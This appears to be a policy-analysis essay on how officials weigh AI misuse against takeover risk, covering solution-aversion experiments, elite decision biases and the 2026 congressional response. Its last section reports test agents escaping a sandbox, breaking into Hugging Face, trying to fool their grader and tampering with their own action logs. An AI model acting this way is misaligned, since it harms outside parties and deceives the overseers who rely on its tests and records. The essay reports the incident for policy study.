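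People can oppose a remedy without denying the danger, and solution aversion is an explanation only of denial. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of arguments against worrying about AI, separates people who deny that there is a problem from people who accept the problem but argue against trying to solve it, perhaps because they think nobody can. A legislator who says that takeover is a real danger but a pause would cost too much may be wrong about the pause, but disliking it hasn't made them doubt the danger.

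### The climate experiment

The term "solution aversion" comes from Campbell and Kay's *Solution Aversion* (2014), which asks why Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do. One possible reason is that Republicans find climate change less frightening, and another is that they dislike its best-known remedies, which involve taxes and regulation. Three of the paper's four studies concern the environment and the fourth concerns crime. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), the experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each.

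In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. They then evaluated a policy that emphasised either regulation, such as a carbon tax, or free-market solutions, such as innovative green technology. Finally, they estimated how much temperatures would rise. Only 22% of the Republicans who read about regulation expected a rise of at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55% of those who read about free-market solutions. The type of policy made no difference to the Democrats' estimates.

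Some participants may have assumed the policy would work when they answered. If so, Republicans should have expected *less* warming with the remedy they preferred, but they expected more.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. Even if this experiment had the largest of the samples and half the participants were Republicans, only about 47 Republicans would have read each version. The 95% confidence interval for the 33-point difference would then run from roughly 15 to 50 points.

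The effect isn't limited to Republicans. In the crime study, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how common violent home break-ins were when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws than when it was tighter ones. This is the paper's best evidence that the aversion depends on the remedy and not on a general conservative distrust of science.

A more innocent explanation, though, is that a remedy can suggest who is giving the warning and why. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is serious, and that a neutral expert would warn about it 90% of the time if it were serious and 30% of the time if it weren't. The expert's warning should raise the official's estimate to 43%. Someone who has always wanted to regulate the industry might warn just as often if the danger were serious, but 70% of the time if it weren't, so that person's warning should raise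 the estimate to only 24%. If Republicans assumed that the statement about temperatures came from people who wanted a carbon tax anyway, it was reasonable for them to trust it less.

### Later tests

In September 2020, researchers ran a similar study about COVID-19 with 438 Americans. Participants watched a one-minute video that presented either government regulation or market competition as the way to deal with the pandemic. Both videos ended with a forecast that 280,000 Americans would die by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines, and 480,000 if they didn't. Participants then gave their own estimates for each case.

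Conservatives gave higher estimates after the market video, as solution aversion predicts, but only for the case where people followed the guidelines. When the researchers compared people by their support for free markets instead, the effect appeared only in the other case. A strong effect should have appeared in both cases on both measures.

The results on immigration were also mixed. In Brookfield's (2016) *Motivated disbelief in immigration policy*, 50 students read that 63% of injured undocumented workers in the United States had received little or no care, and that employers had withheld wages from 40% of undocumented workers. The students then read either a lenient or a strict proposal for giving such workers legal status. Economically conservative students who read the lenient proposal put the share of injured workers without proper care about 13 percentage points lower than those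 who read the strict one. Their estimates of withheld wages showed no such pattern.

In a second study, with 243 people recruited online, conservatives who disliked the policy they read about gave lower estimates for both problems. But Brookfield could not randomly assign people to dislike a policy, and some may have disliked it because they already thought the problem was small.

A different approach is to offer people a remedy they might find more attractive. In a study of 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in England, Dan Kahan and four colleagues told some participants about geoengineering (using technology to cool the planet) and found that this reduced disagreement about whether climate science was valid. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objects that the text about geoengineering did not match mainstream scientific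 opinion. If so, the participants may have been reacting to a better remedy than the one that exists.

In an April 2024 experiment with 2,509 Americans, other researchers gave some participants a balanced account of one form of geoengineering, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This *raised* average concern about global warming, except among people who also read a message about cutting emissions. Perhaps people thought that scientists would consider something so drastic only if the problem were serious. A proposal to let the government switch off data centres could similarly persuade some officials that the danger from AI is real.

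The largest study in this area gives more reason for doubt. In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) tested 4,000 American adults for *motivated reasoning*, in which people reach the conclusion they want to reach. They expected it to help explain why people deny that humans cause climate change, but the results went against their hypotheses. They did not repeat Campbell and Kay's experiment, so the 2014 result could still be right. But solution aversion is a kind of motivated reasoning, and their sample was more than twenty times as large as any in Campbell and Kay's paper.

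Solution aversion is probably real in some circumstances, but the later studies suggest that it is less reliable than the figures of 22% and 55% imply. The studies also tested only members of the public. Politicians engage in motivated reasoning too, but they have staff to check their facts and often know of several remedies for the same problem.

### Who pays for each remedy

Solution aversion can explain a preference for misuse stories only if officials dislike the remedies for takeover more than the remedies for misuse. Many probably do, because the remedies for takeover mainly burden the AI industry.

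| Remedy | Main danger it addresses | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Misuse | Companies that sell DNA, and scientists who wait longer for their orders |
| Filtering requests to chatbots | Misuse | AI companies, and users who get no answer to innocent questions |
| Prosecuting offenders | Misuse | Offenders, and taxpayers who fund the police and courts |
| Limits on open-weight models | Misuse | Developers that publish their models, and the universities and small firms that use them |
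| Pausing development | Takeover | AI companies and their investors, and anyone who would have benefited from better AI sooner |
| Limiting computing power | Takeover | Chipmakers, data-centre owners and AI companies |
| Mandatory shutdown powers | Takeover | AI companies, and customers who lose a service they rely on |

The disruption a remedy causes also depends on what it restricts and for how long. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes three places where someone could control an AI system. A government could license the specialised chips that the most advanced systems need, a developer could cut off access to a model or restrict what it can do, or someone could disconnect a data centre's electricity or network. Restricting one model for an afternoon might inconvenience a few thousand customers, while cutting the power to a data centre would affect everyone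 whose software runs there.

Limits on *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, are an important exception. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't filter what people ask the model or take back the copies. An extremist group could remove the safeguards and use the model in private. Limits on publishing weights therefore address misuse, but unlike DNA screening, they could destroy an AI developer's business.

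This makes open-weight models a useful test. If solution aversion affects officials' judgment, an official who is friendly to the AI industry should take the danger of AI-designed bioweapons seriously when the remedy is DNA screening, but start to doubt it when the remedy is a ban on publishing models.

Some remedies for loss of control are also fairly easy for officials to accept. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed research on controlling AI systems, which nobody has much reason to oppose. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley suggested making developers pay for damage their systems cause, saying, "If you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Liability would cost AI companies money, but an official who dislikes regulators might accept it because the courts would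 enforce it.

The political left could also dislike a remedy, such as exempting the largest AI companies from competition law so that they could agree to slow down together. An official who distrusts large corporations might then find the danger less convincing, much as supporters of gun control did with the danger of break-ins.

### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

At the same hearing, senators disagreed about the most common objection to slowing AI development, that China would carry on. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because limits that China did not share could put the United States at a disadvantage. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if America did, and wanted to keep developing AI while strengthening safeguards.

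Neither of them denied the danger in the remarks Liu quotes. Vice President Vance had likewise said in 2025 that takeover worried him but that China made him unsure about a pause. Three politicians are a small sample, and senators who find the subject silly may not attend a hearing on "rogue AI". But if solution aversion were the main obstacle, we would expect at least some of the politicians who bring up China to say the danger is exaggerated.

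Objecting to a pause can be rational. Suppose an official sees a 10% chance of an AI takeover if the United States and China race, and a 20% chance that China gains a decisive lead. The official counts a takeover as 100 units of harm and a Chinese lead as 10. An American pause would reduce the chance of takeover only to 8%, because China would continue, and would raise the chance of a Chinese lead to 50%. Expected harm would therefore rise from 12 units to 13.

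| | Harm avoided from takeover | Extra harm from a Chinese lead | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| America pauses alone | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| America pauses alone, but China also becomes more cautious | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both countries pause | 7 | 0 | 7 |

In the second row, the chance of a Chinese lead rises only to 30%. In the third, the chance of takeover falls to 3% and the chance of a Chinese lead stays at 20%. The official should oppose the first pause and support the other two, even though in all three cases the official believes there is a 10% chance of takeover if nothing changes.

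The Democrat Ruben Gallego was in effect arguing for the second row when he asked why China's government, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in its own economy. This is a good reason to doubt that China would ignore the danger completely. But the government could keep unreliable agents away from its citizens and still let its companies build more powerful models, so Gallego's point doesn't settle whether China would slow down.

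Officials who accept the China objection may conclude that a danger nobody can prevent isn't worth thinking about, and later come to treat it as unreal. The objection could also apply to misuse. If America banned open-weight models but other countries did not, terrorists could download a foreign one, and American developers would have lost customers for very little gain in safety. Officials who raise China only when the subject is takeover may be using it to support a conclusion they reached for other reasons.

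### What voters choose when they hear the other side

Pollsters often ask people whether they support a rule on AI without mentioning any drawback. The AI Policy Institute tried to avoid this in a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters by making them choose between two approaches in most of its policy questions. Respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative to the ban was no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%.

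Support for a remedy therefore depends heavily on the alternative. Similarly, 57% chose a local ban on data centres when the alternative was data centres without any AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety standards. An official who sees a poll showing majority support for banning powerful AI should check what the other option was.

The poll is less informative about whether people would accept the drawbacks of regulation. The option without regulation made users responsible for illegal activity, which is far from the strongest argument against regulation. It would be more informative to ask whether people still wanted the standards if they delayed a new medicine by two years or eliminated a thousand local jobs. One question did have people choose between a focus on safety review and a focus on AI's opportunities, and 69% chose safety while 19% chose opportunities.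 Another limitation is that the sample came from online panels that people choose to join.

The standards in the main question covered both AI-made bioweapons and AI that evades human control, so we can't tell from the answers which danger voters had in mind. 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed with a separate statement that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. Voters who believed in the danger but opposed action by Congress had no good way to answer. If a dislike of government made Republican voters doubt the danger, far fewer of them should have agreed with a statement that called for action by Congress, but the gap between the parties was small enough to be due to chance.

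This is some evidence against solution aversion among ordinary Republicans, though "Congress should ensure" is much vaguer than a carbon tax and people tend to agree with statements in surveys. More specific remedies could divide them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured both how risky people thought AI was and whether they supported specific remedies, including a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. But we can't tell from such a survey whether fear leads people to support a ban or dislike of bans leads them to see less danger. In focus groups, people backed specific rules whether or not they feared catastrophe, so support for a remedy can also be unrelated to belief in the danger.

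### Four explanations for the same vote

The Republican leaders who were in no hurry to act on the warnings of September 2026 may have doubted the danger because they dislike regulation. They may also have judged that the costs were too high, followed their party, or listened to lobbyists. Any of these reasons would produce the same votes, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

| Explanation | Does a more objectionable remedy reduce belief in the danger? | What else would we expect to see? |
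|---|---|---|
| Solution aversion | Yes, even in anonymous answers | Belief recovers when someone proposes a remedy the official likes |
| Honest cost-benefit judgement | No, only support for the remedy | Support rises when the costs fall, for example if China accepts the same limits |
| Party loyalty | Only if the remedy suggests which party is behind it | Support changes when the other party proposes the same thing |
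| Industry lobbying | Perhaps in public | Positions change after meetings with companies, or differ from anonymous answers |

Party loyalty is a serious alternative explanation, because Republicans in the climate experiment may have taken a carbon tax as a sign that the statement came from Democrats. In another American experiment, researchers varied the costs of real climate proposals and which party backed them. Higher costs did not consistently put people off, but people tended to prefer their own party's proposals. The experiment measured support for policies, so it can't show whether party loyalty also changes people's beliefs about a danger.

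Lobbying is harder to study by experiment, since nobody can randomly assign lobbyists to senators. Researchers could instead compare what legislators say in public with what they say anonymously. An official who privately puts the chance of takeover at 20% but dismisses it in speeches is not showing solution aversion, because he or she still believes in the danger. Lobbyists can also change what officials sincerely believe, sometimes with good arguments, so researchers would also need records of meetings and donations.

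The most useful experiment would give legislators the same account of a takeover, from the same named source, and change only the remedy. Some would read about a pause in AI development and others about liability for damage. Both groups would then estimate the probability of a takeover if nothing changed, and say separately whether they supported the remedy. Other groups would read about a bioweapon attack, with either DNA screening or a ban on open-weight models as the remedy. Solution aversion could explain a preference for misuse stories only if the remedy changed the estimates.

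Researchers would need about 30 Republicans to read each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Campbell and Kay's. To detect a true difference of 10 points, such as 35% against 45%, they would need about 370 for each version. Testing just two versions would then take about 740 Republicans, which is more than the total membership of Congress, so researchers would have to turn to the more than 7,000 state legislators.

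## Do officials judge risk as the public does?

Most of the experiments behind the psychological explanations tested students or members of the public, so they help explain policy only if officials respond in the same way. Officials and the public have usually given similar answers when researchers asked them the same questions. But those questions were about subjects such as disease, schools and public spending, and few of them tested dread, memorable examples or intent. American environmental policy has also followed public fears in some well-known cases, but officials may have been responding to worried voters rather than sharing their worry.

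### The same experiments on both groups

In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer brought together 26 studies that had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on an elite group, such as politicians, civil servants or military officers. He compared the size of each experiment's effect on the two groups. For example, if an argument raised support for a policy by 20 points among citizens and by 25 points among legislators, the gap would be 5 points. After a correction for the number of tests, only 19 of the 162 gaps (12%) were larger than chance would explain.

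*Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) confirms this result but questions how much we can learn from it. When Guntermann and Lenz removed irrelevant comparisons and combined similar ones, the share of clear gaps rose to 23%. More importantly, most of the messages and scenarios in these experiments had no clear effect on either group. Only 28 significantly affected the public, and only 30 affected the elites. A message that affects neither group gives little evidence about whether they respond alike. Among the 30 that affected elites, 63% had a significantly different effect on the public.

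That last figure probably exaggerates the difference, because selecting messages that clearly moved a small group of elites also selects for effects inflated by chance. Small samples can also hide real gaps. If a message moved citizens by 20 points and politicians not at all, a study of 1,000 citizens and 100 politicians would have only a 48% chance of finding a significant gap, assuming about half of each group supports the policy.

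The most relevant comparisons for AI risk are those that tested well-known psychological biases. Guntermann and Lenz's counts imply that 24 of these remained after the combining, and that only five showed a significant gap between elites and the public before the correction for multiple tests, compared with 27 of the 66 other comparisons. Elites may therefore resemble the public more in their mental shortcuts than in their reactions to political arguments.

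### Lives saved and lives lost

Two of the larger studies of officials used a problem by Tversky and Kahneman. In one version, a disease threatens 12,000 people. One treatment will certainly save 4,000, while another has a one-third chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. On average, both save 4,000. Other participants read about the same treatments in terms of deaths, so they are told that 8,000 people will die with the first. People tend to choose the safe option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

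In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave a version of this problem to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to citizens of the same countries. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) gave another version to staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. The table shows how many people chose the gamble.

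| | When reading about lives saved | When reading about deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 154 members of parliament | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| 1,557 citizens | 36% | 71% | 35 points |
| 2,591 development staff | 22% | 65% | 43 points |
| Participants in the original study | 28% | 78% | 50 points |

The wording had a large effect on every group. Banuri and colleagues' version was slightly flawed because it didn't say that the people the treatment failed to save would die, so some staff may have assumed they would recover. Still, the results suggest that an official could choose a cautious AI policy when a briefing describes the options in terms of lives saved, but a riskier one when it describes them in terms of deaths.

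Sheffer and colleagues also conclude that politicians are more prone than citizens to the sunk-cost fallacy, continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. In their scenario, a government had put $500 million into a loan programme and got back either $450 million or $300 million. The department running it wanted another $100 million, and 84% of politicians would have agreed, compared with 71% of citizens.

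This is weaker evidence than it seems. According to *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, participants read that spending the extra $100 million would probably recover that sum and all the missing money, which would make it an excellent investment. The fallacy also implies that people should be keener to continue after a larger loss, but politicians were slightly less keen after the larger loss than after the smaller one (81% against 86%). Perhaps politicians trusted the department's projections more than citizens did.

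The same study found little evidence that an approaching election makes politicians impatient. Politicians and citizens required about the same future payoff to make a two-year wait worthwhile (14.3 and 14.6 in the study's units). The politicians' figure was 14.7 when an election was mentioned and 14.0 when it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Reading unwelcome evidence

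The experiments on solution aversion tested only members of the public. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) studied a related problem in politicians, whether they can read evidence correctly when they dislike what it shows. They emailed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 took part. A sample of 1,006 citizens later answered the same questions.

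In one experiment, councillors compared parents' satisfaction with two schools. One school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, while the other had 47 and 9. The second school performed better despite having fewer satisfied parents, because they made up a higher share of the total (84% against 77%). When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters of councillors got this right, whatever their politics.

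Other councillors saw the same numbers with the schools labelled public and private, and their answers depended on whether they preferred public or private services. In this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, 84% to 98% of the councillors who most welcomed the correct answer found it, compared with 38% to 61% of those who least welcomed it. Citizens showed a similar, slightly weaker pattern.

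A further experiment varied the amount of evidence. Councillors compared a public and a private provider of physical rehabilitation using figures for one, three or five kinds of injury. When the private provider did better, more evidence made councillors' preferences matter more. The published estimates imply the following chances of a correct answer:

| | One kind of injury | Five kinds of injury |
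|---|---|---|
| Strongest supporters of private services | 77% | 92% |
| Strongest supporters of public services | 50% | 42% |

The gap widened mostly because councillors who liked the correct answer got better at finding it, while those who disliked it got only a little worse. The pattern was also not statistically significant when the public provider did better, so the experiment is weak evidence that facts backfire. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen, two members of the research team, say they still expect evidence to change politicians' attitudes eventually.

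Civil servants are supposed to be more impartial, but Banuri and colleagues found a similar problem among development staff. When a table showed results for a skin cream, 65% of staff read it correctly, but only 45% did when the same numbers were about the minimum wage. Staff did worse when the numbers contradicted their views on inequality, but the effect was fairly small, with people who held extreme views only six or seven points less accurate than people with neutral ones. Views that matched the data also helped people read it, so ideology can't explain most of the 20-point drop. The minimum-wage question may just have been harder to follow.

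These results make it more plausible that an official who dislikes regulation would misread evidence about the dangers of AI. However, the results concern attitudes to familiar political questions, and many officials do not yet have a settled attitude to AI takeover.

### Radon and toxic waste

Experiments can't show whether any of this affects policy, because the officials in them aren't making real policy decisions. Environmental regulation offers better evidence. In 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency published *Unfinished Business*, a report in which about 75 of its managers and experts compared the risks of 31 environmental problems. They concluded that the agency's priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched the group's own estimates of risk. Hazardous waste sites received a lot of the agency's effort but ranked fairly low on most kinds of risk, while indoor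 radon, a natural radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, received little effort but ranked high.

The contrast between toxic dumps and radon looks a bit like the one between misuse and takeover. A toxic dump usually has an owner to blame, and in the late 1970s the contaminated neighbourhood of Love Canal in New York State had given Americans a vivid example. Radon seeps out of the ground, and nobody can see or smell it.

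But the experts had mostly judged the risks that remained after existing controls. Suppose hazardous waste would cause 1,000 illnesses a year without regulation, and regulation prevents 900 of them. The experts would count only the remaining 100, and might conclude that the agency was spending too much on hazardous waste. The ranking also left out the cost of reducing each risk. A low-ranking problem with a cheap solution can deserve more money than a high-ranking one that nobody knows how to solve.

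In 1999, the economists Kip Viscusi and James Hamilton published a study of clean-up decisions under Superfund, the federal programme for hazardous waste sites. They estimated that the clean-up at most sites would prevent less than a tenth of one case of cancer, at a cost of over $100 million per case. They found that political factors and common errors in judging risk both helped to explain how strict the clean-ups were. For example, clean-ups tended to be stricter where more people voted.

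### Two routes from public fear to policy

Public perception can reach policy because officials share it or because they respond to voters who hold it. Either could produce the same decision. As a simple model, suppose that the priority *P* an official gives to a danger is:

*P = (1 − w)O + wV*

Here *O* is the official's own worry, *V* is how worried the official thinks voters are, and *w* is the weight the official gives to voters. One senator might privately rate AI misuse at 40 out of 100, think voters rate it at 80, and give both equal weight. Another might rate it at 60 and ignore voters. Both would give it a priority of 60.

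Agreement between politicians and voters therefore doesn't show whether politicians share voters' opinions or defer to them. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with the majority opinion in their district 66% of the time. They might never think about voters and share the majority's opinion on 66% of bills. Or they might obey voters on 32% of bills and vote at random on the rest, which also gives 66% (32% + half of 68%).

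An experiment can separate the two by changing *V* and leaving *O* alone. If both senators see a poll in which voters rate misuse at only 40, the first should lower the priority of misuse to 40 and the second shouldn't react. In a similar experiment in New Mexico in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent some state legislators poll results from their own districts on a spending proposal. Those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted than those who did not get the results. To test the other route, researchers could give officials a vivid account of an AI danger, then ask for an anonymous estimate of its probability. A change in that estimate would be hard to attribute to voters.

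The Environmental Protection Agency's report is some evidence that the public's view of risk affects policy through voters. The agency's experts ranked risks differently from the public, but Congress wrote the laws they had to carry out and set their budget. The link between voter turnout and strict clean-ups is also consistent with this, because turnout doesn't affect how poisonous a county's soil is. But counties with high turnout may also have richer residents who can hire lawyers and put pressure on the agency directly.

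Voters can influence an official only through what the official believes about them, and those beliefs are often wrong. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) found that American state legislators in both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared 4,852 foreign policy elites with 13,687 members of the public and found that the elites thought the public was more inward-looking than it really was. An official could similarly neglect AI takeover because they wrongly believe that voters find it silly.

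The two routes can also merge. Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* reports that people in general overestimate how much the public agrees with them. If officials do this, a senator frightened by a story about bioweapons will also believe that voters are frightened. The senator may then sincerely say that voters demand action, even though the concern began with the senator. Kertzer and colleagues found that elites' mistakes about public opinion on foreign policy came mainly from stereotypes about the public, so such projection may not be the usual cause of error.

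Politicians may also resist public opinion more than the model implies. In theory, they have a reason to pander when voters know less than they do and can't observe a policy's results, which would often be true of measures against takeover. Woon (2014), in *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice*, created these conditions in a laboratory game. The voters rewarded pandering, though less than the theory predicted. The people playing politicians mostly failed to take advantage of this.

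### Advice, procedure and time

Officials have advisers and staff to help them, which participants in experiments usually don't. Sheffer and Loewen say in *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (Good Authority, 2018) that expert advisers do not seem to stop politicians from making the same errors as everyone else. Their study can't really show this, because the politicians answered on a tablet or laptop during an interview, without asking an adviser. Dercon's *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins* (2016) makes the more careful point that biased staff do not necessarily make a biased organisation.

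Even a short discussion may help with some errors. Banuri and colleagues had 81 British development officials answer the questions alone in the morning and again in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the tables rose by 12%, and a World Bank brief reports that the sunk-cost error disappeared. Discussion did not reduce the effect of describing treatments in terms of lives or deaths, perhaps because that problem has no correct answer for one person to point out. But nobody answered alone both times, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

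Surprisingly, having to justify a decision seems to make politicians more biased. Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, asked some Danish councillors to explain their reading of a table to someone who disagreed. The gap in accuracy between those who most and least welcomed the correct answer grew from 35 points to 54. Among citizens, the gap shrank from 51 points to 34, though this change was not quite statistically significant. In a separate experiment, councillors spent more time on the figures when they had to justify their answers, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

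The increase in bias came from councillors who had held office for at least five years. Perhaps they had learned to treat a demand for reasons as the start of a debate to win. If so, a public hearing on AI takeover could make an experienced senator's judgement worse, and a private conversation might work better. However, the comparison by time in office was exploratory, and a threat to a politician's reputation may have a different effect. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that American state legislators were less likely to receive a bad rating from fact-checkers after getting letters about the political risks of making false statements.

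Formal risk assessment should reduce the influence of vivid stories by making officials answer the same questions about every danger. Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018) explain in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* how experts assess a chemical. The experts establish what harm it can do, how the harm depends on the dose and how much people are exposed to, then combine the answers into an estimate of risk. Experts can still disagree, as they have about whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer.

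Officials' decisions also depend on the rules for using an assessment. Superfund generally requires action when a person's lifetime risk of cancer from a site exceeds 1 in 10,000, however few people are exposed. If five people each face a risk of 1 in 1,000, the site would generally require clean-up, even though we would expect only 0.005 cases. If 50,000 people each face a risk of 1 in 20,000, we would expect 2.5 cases, 500 times as many, yet the site can fall below the threshold. For AI takeover, nobody can yet complete the equivalent of the dose and exposure steps, so an agency that insisted on them might ignore takeover altogether.

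Officials probably rely more on shortcuts when they have little time and depend on outside advice, although none of these experiments varied either condition. Banuri and colleagues designed their tables so that comparing the most obvious pair of numbers gives the wrong answer, and a busy staffer may never look at the rest. Outside advice can save that staffer time, but advisers differ. Clahsen and colleagues describe a distinction between an *issue advocate*, who argues for one policy, and an *honest broker*, who sets out all the reasonable ones. Many of the campaigners and company heads who talk to Congress about AI are issue advocates. An official can get an independent opinion on screening DNA orders from a university biologist, but on AI takeover, many of the people who know the most advanced systems best work for the companies that build them.

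## What did officials do when an AI system caused the harm without a human attacker?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without being told to. Members of Congress responded with bills, an inquiry and a hearing on "rogue AI". So a concrete event can get officials' attention even without a malicious human. But none of the bills had become law by early December, and the largest burst of concern followed a warning about the future rather than the intrusion.

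### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could solve hacking problems in a closed environment. Some of the agents running on these models left the environment, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

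The agents attacked Hugging Face to hide their cheating. They had already found a way to produce answers without properly solving the problems, and they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic marking worked so that they could fool it. They also tampered with records of their own actions. This is a little like the story of the research company, whose AI systems write the reports that managers read. But the agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain power, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack.

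Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the Hugging Face intrusion the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out a whole attack against its developer's intentions. By contrast, Chinese state-sponsored hackers had directed an earlier espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. The Hugging Face intrusion was therefore a clear case of misalignment. It also met the broad definition of loss of control in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, but not Bengio and colleagues' stricter one.

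Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but the public did not know whose system was responsible until OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had carried it out. In between, the natural guess was that a criminal or a foreign government was using AI. The first bills came two days after OpenAI's announcement, which should have made the story less alarming if officials mainly needed a human culprit. This is only weak evidence that they did not need one, because the five days before the announcement gave Congress little time to react, and OpenAI's name made the story bigger.

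### From the first bills to the White House accord

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in an emergency. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

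The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, cited the intrusion as proof that the danger was "no longer theoretical". But the bill came only two days after OpenAI's announcement, so Lieu and Moran had probably started writing it earlier. The other major House bill, the FRONTIER Act, appeared the same day, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a June draft and would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk.

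The intrusion had a clearer effect on Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who then sought to add wording about containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The intrusion may have convinced officials that the danger is real, but the kill-switch bill might not cover a similar incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems that companies offer to others, but the intrusion began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Covino and colleagues think the intrusion also fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York.

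On 8 September, Jacob Coxon issued his warning about extinction and announced that he had quit Anthropic. He had worked there for four months and gave up his equity, Solender reports. Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's alignment research, agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%.

Dozens of members of Congress then called for action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. According to the Reuters report *'AI could kill all humans'* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), the reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI companies' staff and included lawmakers who rarely take a strong position on AI.

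Hawley's inquiry into the intrusion became public the same week. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he called the company's handling of the test "reckless" and asked 16 questions (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). The inquiry came seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement but within two days of Coxon's. Hawley said he was responding to OpenAI's late-August technical report, but his letter also cited the extinction warnings, so either could have prompted it.

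Congressional leaders showed much less urgency. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Johnson also said a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Unlike the senators who raised China at the later hearing, he both played down the danger and rejected the remedy, as solution aversion predicts. But he was also agreeing with his party's leader, so party loyalty explains his remarks equally well.

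On 29 September, executives of AI companies met Trump and Johnson at the White House and signed a voluntary accord that made each company responsible for developing its technology safely, with several layers of controls and audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on "rogue AI" the day after the executives signed the accord. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators that the recent incidents were "our warning shots". Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said there was a growing understanding that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

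The table gives the last reported position of each bill.

| Bill | Origin | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Introduced on 23 July | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November; Lieu wants it passed before the new Congress sits |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Introduced on 23 July, from a June draft | Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but no new text had followed by late November |
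| Safety bill (Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune) | Builds on a bill from the previous Congress | Talks at a standstill on 29 September |
| Federal testing of advanced AI (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Introduced before the intrusion | Both sponsors pressed for a vote in September |
| Liability for AI agents (Hawley) | Announced on 29 September | Not yet introduced at the time of the hearing |
| Required shutdown mechanism (Kennedy) | Planned for 16 September | No timetable for a vote in September |
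| Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence (Sanders) | Announced in September | No timetable for a vote in September |

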